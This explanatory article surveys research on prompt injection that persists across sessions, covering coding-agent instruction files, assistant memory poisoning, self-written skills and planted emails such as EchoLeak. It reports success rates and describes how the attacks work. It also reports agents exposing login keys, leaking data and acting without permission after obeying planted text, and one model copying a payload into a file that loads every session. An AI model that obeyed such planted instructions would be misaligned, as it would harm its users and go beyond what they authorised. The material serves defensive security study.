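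The formula can badly overstate the risk, though, because real attempts are not independent. In February 2026, Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. At that rate, the formula makes success within 200 attempts practically certain, but the measured figure was 78.6%, probably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. With safeguards, the figure for 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded, even without safeguards.

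These results are already older than the latest products. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, ten weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra, and covers two new models.

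## How long does planted text last in project files?

An instruction planted in a project file stays there until a person or an agent removes it, and agents often leave it in place even after refusing to follow it. In the main experiment on this question, Gadgil and colleagues ran 120 series of three sessions, with a single payload in each series. The payload was still in the stored files at the end of 92 series.

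### Automatic loading

Many coding agents look for an instruction file, in which a team records how to build the project and which conventions to follow. Anthropic's Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md, and OpenAI's Codex uses AGENTS.md. The harness puts the file's contents into the context at the start of a session, whatever the task. If the soup sentence were in such a file, the agent would receive it even in a session about the printers.

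Other files load only under certain conditions. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code loads the instruction files in the folder where the session starts and in every folder above it. An instruction file in a subfolder loads once the agent reads or edits another file there. An instruction file can also import a second file, which then loads with it. But if it contains only a written instruction to read the second file, that file's text reaches the model only if the agent decides to open it. Project notes and lists of preferences are often referenced this way.

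When a conversation grows too long, Claude Code condenses it, then rereads the project's main instruction file from disk and puts the full text back in the context. A payload in that file therefore returns word for word, while one that arrived in an email may be lost when the conversation is condensed.

Codex works similarly. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, it reads the instruction files before doing any work, joins them in order from the project's top folder down to the current one, and does this again on every run. If someone deletes a payload from the file, the next run starts without it, unless a copy remains elsewhere.

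### Why agents treat these files as the user's wishes

The user or the user's team usually wrote the instruction file, and the harness presents it as theirs. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, describe what the model receives. Claude Code inserts the file into a user message and tells the model that these instructions override its default behaviour. Codex also inserts the file into a user message and labels it as instructions. The project's code, by contrast, reaches the model as tool output.

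A payload in an instruction file therefore gets around the training that makes models rank tool output below instructions.

In October 2026 Xu and Wu tested how strongly agents favour a project's instruction file over its existing code. They built 40 small projects in which the file asked for one set of coding conventions and the code used another. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each. About 90% of the agents' choices followed the file. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs, but 86% of its choices in those runs still followed the file. When the researchers added a sentence to the user's personal instruction file giving existing code precedence, 91% of choices followed the code.

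These files were out of date, not malicious, so the results don't show how often the same models would obey a harmful payload. The file's wording may also matter as much as its position in the context, since the file contains commands and the code doesn't. Still, the experiment shows that a recent agent can notice a problem with an instruction file, report it and follow the file anyway.

A referenced file arrives as tool output, so by this account it should carry less weight. However, the instruction file, which the agent trusts, directs the agent to read it. In the workspace that Gadgil and colleagues built, this gave the agent a reason to trust the referenced file of behaviour rules, which also described itself as the only authority on how the user wanted the agent to behave.

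### The *Bad Memory* experiment

Gadgil and colleagues created a workspace for a fictional software engineer, with one folder for coding and another for personal finance. They tested Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and Codex with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. They used three payloads and put each in the file where it would look most natural:

- **Login key.** A rule in the automatically loaded instruction file for coding required new code to read and print the user's private login key.
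- **Outdated library.** A note in a referenced file of coding preferences required the agent to install an old version of a software library with known security flaws.
- **Credit card.** A rule in the referenced file of general behaviour rules required the agent to recommend a particular card in every answer about money.

The user's requests mentioned none of this. The user asked for a new search algorithm with the first two payloads and for advice on everyday spending with the third. In single sessions, with ten trials for each combination of model and payload, the attacks succeeded on average 63.3% of the time against Haiku 4.5, 60.0% against GPT-5.5, 30.0% against Opus 4.7 and 23.3% against GPT-5.2.

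The researchers then ran three sessions in sequence, and any changes the agent made to the files carried over from one session to the next. The first was a test session like those above. In the second, the user asked for an overview of the coding project or of their finances, which gave the agent a chance to reorganise its files. The third was another test session with the same payload.

| Model | Login key | Outdated library | Credit card | Average |
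|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 60%, then 100% | 80%, then 10% | 10%, then 0% | 43.3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0%, then 0% | 70%, then 90% | 0%, then 0% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% | 40%, then 20% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0%, then 0% | 80%, then 10% | 100%, then 90% | 46.7% |

*Attack success rates in the first and second test sessions, from Gadgil and colleagues.*

| Payload | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
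|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login key | 100% | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Outdated library | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card | 60% | 90% | 50% | 100% |
| Average | 86.7% | 96.7% | 50.0% | 73.3% |

*Persistence rates at the end of the same series, from Gadgil and colleagues.*

Payloads persisted more often with the Claude models than with the Codex models. One sentence in the paper reverses the two, but the tables clearly show this order.

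The library payload survived in all 40 series. It looked like routine project housekeeping, and even the agents that didn't carry it out left it in the files. The login-key payload, which was much more obviously harmful, survived in 22 of the 40.

An attack's success rate can fall in the second test session even if the agent has not become more careful. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 installed the library in 80% of first sessions and 10% of second ones, a drop largely explained by the library already being there. GPT-5.2's rate for the login key fell from 30% to zero, but it had removed that payload by the end of every series, so it may have had no instruction left to follow.

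The figures are rough because each cell had only ten trials. Haiku 4.5 exposed the login key in 80% of the single sessions but in 60% of the first sessions of a series, although the two set-ups were the same. A rate of 60% in ten trials is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%.

The experiment also tested each goal in only one file. GPT-5.5 always refused to expose the login key and almost always recommended the card, but the login-key payload was in an automatically loaded file and the card payload was in a referenced one. The difference probably reflects how harmful the two requests looked, but the experiment can't separate that from the effect of the file or show whether automatic loading makes a payload more effective.

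### Refusing a payload without deleting it

Attacks on Opus 4.7 had an average success rate of 26.7% and a persistence rate of 96.7%. They succeeded only with the library, which the model installed in 16 of 20 test sessions. It refused the other two payloads in all 40 test sessions but left them in the files in 19 of the 20 series.

The paper's credit card example shows how this happened. Opus told the user that the rule looked like a prompt injection, ignored it and answered the question normally. It then recommended deleting the lines and asked whether it should, but nobody answered, so the lines stayed.

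Other models removed planted text from the files. GPT-5.2 removed the login-key payload in all ten series and GPT-5.5 in eight. In the paper's examples, both models replaced it with a security rule of their own. Haiku 4.5 removed the credit-card rule in four series and GPT-5.2 in five.

Removing planted text and refusing to follow it don't always go together. GPT-5.2 had removed every login-key payload by the end, but it followed three of them in the first session. The credit-card rule stayed in the file with GPT-5.5 for a different reason than with Opus. GPT-5.5 treated it as a genuine preference and followed it in 19 of 20 sessions.

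GPT-5.2 also made one payload more dangerous. It never installed the library in the single sessions or in the series that repeated the same payload, which the researchers attribute to a failure to carry out the command, not to caution. In one of their case studies, it copied the requirement into AGENTS.md and left the installation to the user. The original text was in a file that the agent might not open, but the copy was in one that loads in every session. GPT-5.2's attack success rate on this payload was zero in the single sessions and the repeated series, so that measure alone would not have shown the change.

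Opus's caution is reasonable, because an agent that deletes whatever looks suspicious will sometimes delete a rule the user wanted, and GPT-5.2's edit shows that an agent can make things worse when it rearranges its own instructions. But asking first protects later sessions only if somebody reads the question and acts on it. If nobody does, a weaker model may receive the same payload later, for example when a user close to a usage limit switches to a cheaper model, as Gadgil and colleagues point out. Opus left the login-key payload in place in all ten series, and Haiku 4.5 obeyed the same payload in most of its sessions. The researchers didn't run a series that switched models, so it is unknown how often this combination leads to harm.

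Two features of the workspace probably made removal more likely than elsewhere. Its files included an instruction to maintain them without asking permission, though Opus asked anyway. The finance folder also had a rule against favouring particular brands, which both Claude models cited when they identified the credit-card payload. Most real projects probably have no rule that contradicts the payload so directly.

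A warning can also come too late to stop the attack. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) hid data-stealing code in copies of 20 real software projects and ran Codex with GPT-5.4 on them 1,920 times. Adding security rules to the agent's instructions made it warn the user more often but didn't significantly reduce the number of successful attacks. The agent often warned the user after the code had run. The attack succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the user asked the agent to run the project's tests and in 8.6% when the user asked it to fix a bug, probably because running the tests also ran the poisoned file.

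### What one session leaves for the next

Haiku 4.5 exposed the login key in six of ten first sessions and in all ten second sessions. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the increase to code left by the first session. When Haiku followed the payload, it wrote the key-reading lines into the new algorithm's file. In the later session, that file already followed the rule, so the odd instruction looked like established practice and Haiku was less likely to treat it as suspicious.

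This explanation is plausible but can't account for the whole increase. In four of the ten series, Haiku obeyed in the second session even though the first session had not written the code. Some of the increase may be chance, especially since Haiku obeyed in eight of the ten single sessions, where it had no earlier code to copy.

Once an agent has acted on a payload, the project contains both the instruction and the code that the agent wrote because of it. If someone cleans up by deleting only the instruction, the code remains. It can expose the key whenever someone runs it, and a later agent may imitate it.

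The researchers also ran 240 series in which the two test sessions used different payloads, and counted a series as persistent only if both payloads survived. The average persistence rates were 93.3% for Opus 4.7, 81.7% for Haiku 4.5, 40.0% for GPT-5.5 and 23.3% for GPT-5.2. A file can therefore accumulate several attacks without one displacing another.

The order of the attacks made a large difference. When the library attack came first and the login-key attack second, Opus installed the library in 70% of trials and GPT-5.5 in 50%. With the order reversed, neither model installed it. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that recognising the login-key attack made the models more suspicious of other planted text. If so, the models probably picked up that suspicion from the files, since a new session normally starts with an empty context. GPT-5.5 may have read the security rule it had written earlier,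 for example. But refusing one payload didn't always protect against the next, since Opus refused the credit-card rule and then installed the library in 70% of trials.

### Beyond three sessions

The experiment ran no series longer than three sessions, so it can't show whether a payload would last for months. The best available evidence on longer periods comes from ordinary instructions. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) traced 247,694 instructions through the edit histories of 1,867 projects on GitHub. The average file more than tripled in length over its lifetime, because people added instructions much faster than they deleted them.

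Chakrabarti measured age in commits, which are saved sets of changes. Let *h*(*k*) be the chance that someone deletes an instruction at the *k*th commit after it was added, if it has lasted until then. The share that survives *n* commits is:

(1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*n*))

In the data, the chance of deletion fell by half about every three commits. The share of instructions that survive therefore levels off, whereas it would shrink towards zero if the chance stayed constant. Chakrabarti estimates that 74.5% of instructions would never be deleted individually.

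The estimate leaves out wholesale rewrites, in which a single commit removes at least three quarters of a file's instructions. These rewrites accounted for 67% of all disappearances, so the real share of instructions that survive is lower. An instruction that has lasted beyond its first few commits is most likely to disappear when someone rewrites the whole file.

Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why an instruction is there and then hesitate to remove it in case something breaks. Nobody on the team ever knew the reason for a planted instruction, so a maintainer might become suspicious and remove it sooner than an ordinary line, or might leave it in longer.

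Many instruction files also get little attention after someone creates them. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) found that four in ten had only one modification event. Even busy projects can be slow to correct a wrong line. Xu and Wu found that, for 24 days, an instruction file in Codex's own repository contained an instruction for agents to update a document that no longer existed.

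### How payloads get into project files

Gadgil and colleagues planted all their payloads themselves. In early tests, they tried to get the agents to copy instructions from outside content into the agents' instruction files, but this rarely worked. The high persistence rates therefore apply only once a payload is in the file. An attacker still has to get it there, perhaps by publishing an instruction file for others to copy or by tampering with software the user installs. Memories an assistant writes during a conversation are another route.

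Researchers at Cisco showed that a software package can plant text in Claude Code's memory files. The user asked the agent to set up a project and approved an installation, which ran a malicious package. The package rewrote the agent's memory files for every project on the computer and changed settings so that the effect survived new sessions and restarts. In the version tested, Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of these files into the system prompt, the instructions that shape all of the model's replies. When the researchers asked the poisoned agent where to keep a secret access key, it recommended one of the project's shared source files and gave no security warning.

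Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in Claude Code 2.1.50. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), an April interview with Cisco's Idan Habler, calls the method MemoryTrap and describes it as fixed. The change gave the memory files less authority, but they still persist. According to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, Claude Code still loads the start of the main memory file in every conversation, and the file stays until the user or the agent edits or deletes it. Anthropic also told Cisco that it deliberately lets users, and any program running with their permissions, change these files, and that users are responsible for checking the software they install.

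NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a comparable attack on Codex, in which a malicious package could overwrite the instruction file and redirect the agent. In August 2025 OpenAI similarly concluded that this added little to the risk from a malicious package and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, since such a package can already run its own code. The attacker does gain a way to keep influencing the agent's work through a file that the agent treats as trusted.

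Criminals have already used project files to keep an attack going. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a May 2026 attack called Mini Shai-Hulud, which compromised about 323 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript software. The malware added start-up commands to the settings of Claude Code and a code editor, so it would steal credentials again whenever someone opened the project. It then copied itself into other projects on the same computer. Clearing the agent's conversation history would not have removed the malware. But the start-up commands ran as ordinary code, so the attack didn't depend on a model following planted text.

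Attackers can also reach agents through the skills that people download for them. In February, the security firm Snyk (2026) scanned 3,984 skills from two public collections and found at least one critical security problem in 534. Human reviewers confirmed that 76 were malicious, and eight of those were still available when Snyk published its results. The headline's figure of 1,467 "malicious payloads" is misleading because it includes every skill with any security flaw, even careless handling of passwords.

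Snyk advises users to check their agents' memory files for unauthorised changes, since a malicious skill could have altered them, but doesn't count any cases of this. In a separate article, Snyk writes that attackers targeted OpenClaw's memory files in a campaign from 27 to 29 January 2026. ClawHub, the marketplace that carried the skills, then let users report skills and began hiding any with at least three reports. Hiding a skill makes new installations less likely but doesn't remove copies already installed or undo their changes to memory files.

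Planted text seems to be rare in public projects. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, November 2026) reported hidden attacks on agents in the README files of four of GitHub's two million most-starred projects. These were two attacks, each copied once. The count doesn't cover visible payloads or instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, so the number of poisoned instruction files in use is unknown.

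## Can one document change what an assistant remembers?

Yes, in tests from May 2026, a single poisoned document led GPT-5.5 to save a false memory about its user in more than 90% of trials when the model wrote its own memories. The false memory often affected later conversations on related topics but rarely affected others. However, the researchers had refined these attacks, and a simpler one mostly failed against the same model.

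### Who decides what to save

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes two common designs for assistant memory. In the tool design, the model that talks to the user also writes the memories, by calling a memory tool during the conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work this way. In the manager design, a separate program, usually another language model, reads the conversation afterwards and extracts whatever seems worth keeping. Mem0, an open-source memory system, is a popular example.

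If the office manager asks an assistant about the moving document, a model with a memory tool has the soup sentence in its context when it selects what to save, but a memory manager may never receive the document.

Coding agents use variations on both designs. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, Codex consolidates its memories without asking the user. Google's Gemini CLI lets the model edit its memory files directly, but a separate program also extracts skills from finished sessions and puts them in an inbox for the user to approve. None of the other ten agents has such a review step. Hermes loads its two small memory files as a fixed snapshot, so a new memory reaches the context only in a later session. Pi and mini-SWE-agent deliberately carry nothing over from one session to the next.

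The harness also needs a way to put stored memories back into the context. Some products include all of them. Others search for memories close in meaning to the user's request, or have a second model choose the relevant ones. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) argues that models are bad at checking memory unprompted, and that developers have designed their products to compensate. Anthropic's memory tool comes with an instruction to check memory before doing anything else, and ChatGPT inserts memories automatically. These designs make an assistant more useful, but they also make a planted memory more likely to re-enter the context.

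### Writing, retrieval and use

Pulipaka and colleagues broke the attack into the same three stages as Xie and colleagues and measured a rate for each. The write rate is the share of poisoned documents that lead to a stored memory with the attacker's intended meaning. The retrieval rate is the share of those memories that the harness puts in the context of a later conversation. The use rate is the share of later conversations with the false memory in context in which the model's behaviour reflects that memory. The overall success rate is again the product of the three.

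The false memory is often a statement about the user rather than an obvious command. In the soup example, the assistant might store that the manager likes summaries to end with a mention of the canteen. In a later conversation, this would look the same as a preference the manager had actually expressed.

### How often the assistants saved a false memory

The researchers built 700 test cases, each combining an ordinary document with a memory that an attacker might want to plant. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings, program code and patents. In 500 cases, the memory was meant to influence conversation, for example by making the assistant favour a brand, adopt a political slant or believe something false about the user. In the other 200, it was meant to change what an agent does, for example by making it loosen a security setting or send backups to an outsider.

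The researchers imitated real products by reconstructing the instructions, memory tools and document formats that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use, partly from leaked copies. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro ran with a generic set-up. The assistants had no defences beyond those built into the model and its usual instructions.

| Model | Tool design, conversation goals | Tool design, action goals | Manager design, conversation goals | Manager design, action goals |
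|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 75.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 13.6% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 54.2% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78.8% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 86.4% | 82.5% |

*Write rates from Pulipaka and colleagues.*

Sonnet 4.6 was by far the most resistant, especially to goals that involved actions. When it saved nothing, it often told the user that the document contained an instruction it would not follow. The other models usually just answered the user's question, so the user got no warning.

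Write rates were lower in the manager design because the manager received only the user's request and the assistant's reply. The attacker's claim was saved only if the payload caused the assistant to include it in the reply and the manager then selected it as worth saving.

The choice of manager made a large difference. In a smaller test with 70 documents, five inexpensive models each served as the manager for all six assistants. The average write rate ranged from 24.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 63.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The main experiment used Flash-Lite, the most permissive of the five, so a system with a stricter manager would probably do better than the table suggests. The range across assistants was wider, from 11% for Sonnet 4.6 to 57% for DeepSeek V4-Pro when averaged over the five managers, although the paper concludes that the manager matters more than the assistant.

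The quality of the attack mattered even more for some models. The researchers also tried a simpler attack from earlier work. In the tool design, it planted at most 4.2% of the memories with GPT-5.5 and none with Sonnet 4.6. But it planted 59.5% of the action goals and 79.0% of the conversation goals with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker doesn't need much skill against some models.

GPT-5.5's write rate also depended on the harness, and dropped when the researchers gave it Claude's or Gemini's memory tools and document formats.

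The researchers also tried some of the attacks by hand on the real websites. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, Claude with Sonnet 4.6 in 24 of 25, and Kimi in 22 of 25. The simulated results therefore carry over to products that people use. However, these figures don't estimate how often a new attack would work, because the researchers picked the cases from attacks that had already succeeded in the simulation.

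### What happens in later conversations

The next experiment tested 400 of the goals in new conversations without the poisoned document. Half of these conversations were on a topic related to the false memory. For the conversation goals, the user exchanged three to six messages with the assistant. For the action goals, the agent did a task in a simulated OpenClaw workspace.

A second model selected which memories to retrieve. It retrieved 90–98% of the false memories when the topic was related and 3–18% when it was unrelated. The use rates, which apply only to memories already in the context, also depended heavily on the topic.

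| Model | Conversation, related | Conversation, unrelated | Action, related | Action, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 0% | 83% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54% | 0% | 79% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 2% | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 5% | 89% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 78% | 5% | 82% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 85% | 6% | 80% | 11% |

*Use rates from Pulipaka and colleagues, with 100 cases in each cell.*

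The researchers' explanation is that a false memory works best when it looks like useful background to the current request, because the model can then follow it while apparently helping the user. For example, a remembered fondness for the canteen's soup seems relevant when the office manager asks for a summary of the canteen's new opening hours, but would be out of place in a conversation about printers.

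Sonnet 4.6 saved only 6.5% of the action goals in the tool design, but acted on 60% of them when they were already in memory and fitted the task. It therefore resisted mostly at the saving stage. This comparison is slightly unfair to Sonnet, because the researchers gave every model a full set of false memories, whether or not it would have saved them. To get the wording, they asked each model directly to save each goal, and used another model's wording when it refused. Even when asked directly, Sonnet saved only 56.5% of the action goals.

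The low retrieval rates on unrelated topics depend on a model choosing the memories. The researchers also tested a search by similarity of meaning, which returned the closest five of 40 to 60 stored memories. On unrelated topics, it retrieved 3–6% of the false memories about conversation but 98–99% of those about actions. The rate for actions is probably so high because requests to an agent resemble one another, whatever their subject. Products that load every memory, which according to the paper include ChatGPT, always retrieve the false ones.

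### One attack from start to finish

The three rates give an estimate for the whole attack. With GPT-5.5, an action goal, a memory manager and a later task on a related topic, the write rate is 46.5%, the retrieval rate 96% and the use rate 79%:

0.465 × 0.96 × 0.79 ≈ 0.35

About 35% of the poisoned documents would therefore lead to the attacker's action in one related task. For a task on an unrelated topic, the retrieval and use rates are both 13%, and the same calculation gives less than 1%.

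The 35% figure is only an approximation because it multiplies averages. The use rate comes from the standard set of memories, but GPT-5.5 would have written only some of these itself. If it is more likely both to save the milder ones and to act on them, the true rate is higher than 35%.

An appendix to the paper avoids this problem by following each attack through all three stages. It gives an end-to-end rate of 65.0% for GPT-5.5 on related agent tasks. This should be compared with the tool design's estimate of about 69% (0.915 × 0.96 × 0.79), not the manager design's 35%, because the "external memory manager" in the appendix's table is the model that selects memories for retrieval, not one that writes them. The write rate in that table is 79%, which is also much closer to the tool design's 91.5% than to the manager design's 46.5%.

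| Model | Product of the three averages | Same attacks followed throughout |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 63% | 66% |

*Success rates for action goals on related topics in the tool design. The products are calculated from the averages of Pulipaka and colleagues; the last column is from their appendix.*

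The approximation is good for four of the five models. For GPT-5.4, most of the gap comes from the write rate, which is 81% in the appendix and 97% in the main results, probably because the appendix follows a different version of the attack. The appendix has no equivalent figures for memories written by a manager, so the 35% is still an estimate.

These rates also cover only one later task, and the false memory stays in the store afterwards. For GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate on unrelated agent tasks is 2% when a model selects the memories and 11% when all of them are in the context, according to the appendix. Even a 2% rate could matter over dozens of tasks.

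### Why project files seemed harder to change

These write rates seem to conflict with early tests by Gadgil and colleagues, in which outside content rarely got coding agents to change their own instruction files. Both papers tested GPT-5.5, so the difference can't be due to the model alone.

The kind of stored text differed. An assistant's memory tool is for saving small facts about the user, and models call it routinely. Gadgil and colleagues suspect that agents treat their instruction files as more privileged. The systems also differed, with Claude Code and Codex in one case and simulated chat assistants in the other.

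The effort put into the attacks may matter most. Gadgil and colleagues call theirs an initial exploration and give no success rate. Pulipaka and colleagues refined their payload over many rounds, and without that refinement GPT-5.5 also saved almost nothing. Nobody has reported trying a refined attack of this kind on the instruction files of Claude Code or Codex, so those files may still be vulnerable to outside content.

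### What the memory program reads

A separate memory program offers less protection if it reads the poisoned content itself. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this in *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025). The group built a travel assistant with the Amazon Bedrock Agents service and the Amazon Nova Premier model. At the end of each session, the service has a model summarise the conversation, then adds the summary to the agent's system instructions in later sessions.

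In the demonstration, a user asks the assistant to read a web page. The page contains instructions, hidden from the user, that target the summary that goes into the assistant's memory rather than its reply. The assistant answers normally, but the summary includes the attacker's instructions. In a later session, the assistant books a trip as asked and also sends the conversation to the attacker's server.

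In the experiment by Pulipaka and colleagues, the manager received only the request and the reply, so an attack had to appear in the reply before it could reach memory. Amazon's summariser also received the results of tool calls, including the full text of the web page. The attack could therefore reach memory without appearing in the reply, which left the user nothing to notice.

Unit 42 showed that the attack was possible but didn't measure how often it works. The group used Amazon's default summary instructions and left Amazon's optional protection against prompt attacks off. Amazon responded that turning on this protection is an easy and effective remedy. Developers can set the service to keep memories for up to 365 days, so a successful attack could last that long.

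### Raw history and rewritten notes

How an agent stores its history also affects whether a payload survives. In February 2026, Yang, He and colleagues tested this in *Zombie Agents* with web-browsing agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. The agents first did tasks that led them to a malicious page. They then did 20 unrelated tasks, and the researchers counted how often the agents carried out the attacker's command.

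When the agent stored its raw history, the attack succeeded about 77% of the time. The rate fell to about 12% when a model first rewrote the history as a reflection on what had happened, and to between 3% and 15% when it condensed the history into lessons for future use. The researchers rightly conclude that rewriting is not a valid defence, because some commands still became permanent rules, but it did remove most of the risk from these particular attacks.

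Rewriting may do less against the false memories in *Hidden in Memory*. Assistants in that study normally paraphrased what they saved, and the attacker's meaning still usually survived. A made-up preference looks like something a memory should contain, whereas a long command to an agent is out of place in a list of lessons. No experiment has compared the two directly.

Some agents have a simpler memory that keeps the most recent text and drops the oldest. Ordinary payloads disappeared from this memory as new text arrived, but a payload designed to renew itself was still there after all 20 tasks. The researchers also tested a searchable memory with 3,000 entries. Before the later tasks began, the agents went through 300 rounds of exposure to the malicious content, which left about 240 copies of the payload in memory. Those results show the effect of heavy, repeated exposure rather than of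 a single document.

### Planted recommendations in real use

Companies have already tried to plant memories in other people's assistants. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported finding 50 different attempts over 60 days of email traffic. They came from 31 real businesses, including a security vendor, in more than a dozen industries such as health, finance and law. The businesses wanted assistants to remember them as a trusted source or recommend them in future.

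The attempts used links rather than poisoned documents. A company puts a button on its website that offers to summarise the page with AI. Clicking it opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in, including an instruction to remember the company. The assistant receives this text as if the user had typed it, which gives it more authority than text in a document. An assistant that ignores instructions in documents may therefore still obey it.

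Microsoft doesn't report how many of the attempts worked. The effect varied between assistants and changed over time, and some behaviour previously reported in Microsoft's own Copilot no longer occurred. But the technique needs little skill because free software produces the buttons. Promotion also suits this kind of attack. In experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues, memories promoting a product or brand influenced 41.5% of later conversations on average, the highest rate of any conversation goal.

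Most assistants let users see and delete their stored memories, and Microsoft advises people to check them. But a user who has forgotten clicking such a button weeks earlier has little reason to look, and may not recognise a short note about a useful website as an advertisement.

### When agents learn from praise

An agent can also become easier to hijack without anyone planting a memory. Some agents write their own skills from past conversations. In *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects prompt injection. Their October experiments used OpenClaw with MetaClaw, a framework in which a model reads each finished conversation and writes up to three skills for later ones.

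In 12 conversations, a simulated user asked the agent to read something and complete the task described in it. The agent did so, and the user thanked it. In the test that followed, the user asked only for a report or summary of new content, to which an outsider had added a similar task.

| Model | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.7% | 53.5% |
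| GPT-OSS-20B | 11.0% | 38.5% |
| Inkling-Small | 2.2% | 16.2% |

*Average attack success rates over five tasks, from Wang and colleagues.*

The agents had learned to complete tasks they found in files, but not that they should do so only when the user asked. The attack success rate rose in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task, stayed the same in three and fell in two.

The text of the skills shows why the results differed. For one task, GPT-OSS-120B received 17 skills. Seven told it to carry out instructions in files, eight more contained examples of doing so, and none required the user's permission. It followed the injected instructions in 87.5% of the attacks. On a similar task, Qwen3.8-27B received skills that told it to check where an instruction came from and ask the user first. It asked the user or declined every time.

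GPT-5.2 wrote both sets of skills after similar praise. Chance seems to play a large part, because other runs with Qwen3.8-27B on the same task ended with attack success rates of 35.8% and 77.5%.

The user might notice only that the agent has improved. After learning, GPT-OSS-20B delivered the requested summary in 97.5% of conversations on one task, up from 44.2%. It also added someone to a chat channel without permission in 62.5% of them.

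Wang and colleagues also tested a framework that retrains the model itself on user feedback, so there is no stored text to find and delete. The average attack success rate rose by 3.0 to 39.3 percentage points across the three models they tried.

More varied experience helped only when it included examples of the agent leaving tasks in files alone. The researchers took the Qwen3.8-27B run that had ended at 35.8% and added 12 conversations in which the user thanked the agent for reading ordinary files, which left the rate almost unchanged at 35.0%. The rate fell to 5.8% when those files also contained tasks and the user thanked the agent for not acting on them.

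## How long do emails and shared documents stay dangerous?

A planted email or document can hijack an agent as long as it stays somewhere the agent searches and the agent remains vulnerable to it. In simulations from September 2026, one shared file was still compromising new assistants 41 time steps after it first appeared. No study has measured how long planted emails keep working in real mailboxes.

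### How an old email returns to the context

Suppose a stranger emails the office manager about catering and includes an instruction to praise the canteen's soup. The manager never opens the email. Three months later, the manager asks an AI assistant which caterers have written. The assistant searches the mailbox, finds the email and adds its text, including the instruction, to the context.

Many assistants search stored texts using retrieval-augmented generation, which *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) outlines. The software converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and stores the list in an index. It converts the user's request in the same way, compares it with the stored texts, and puts the *k* most similar ones into the context. This basic version does not use a text's age, so it can retrieve an email from last year as easily as one from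 this morning. A product that favours recent messages would be less likely to retrieve old ones.

The search can cover more than email. According to Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Microsoft 365 Copilot searches the user's mailbox, cloud storage and Office files, the organisation's internal sites, and Teams chats. An outsider can't read any of these, but can add text to the mailbox by sending an email. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) warns that any document in a mailbox may reach the model unless the developer carefully restricts retrieval.

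Shared documents return to the context in the same way as emails, but they are easier to remove because deleting one removes it for everyone who used that copy, whereas each recipient of an email has a separate copy.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak an organisation's data. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

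The email took effect when the recipient later asked Copilot a work question and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). The recipient didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The planted instructions led Copilot to include the most sensitive information from its context in the answer. When the recipient's software displayed the answer, it automatically sent that information to the attacker's server. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, a Q&A page from the discoverers, lists what could have leaked: the chat history, anything Copilot had fetched from the organisation's files and messages, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation.

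The discoverers call this a zero-click attack, but it worked only if the recipient used Copilot. The delay between the email's arrival and the leak therefore depended on what the recipient asked and when. Ravia explains that Copilot normally retrieves an email only if its topic is close to the question's. Copilot retrieved the team's test email for questions on various topics, but Ravia doesn't report how often.

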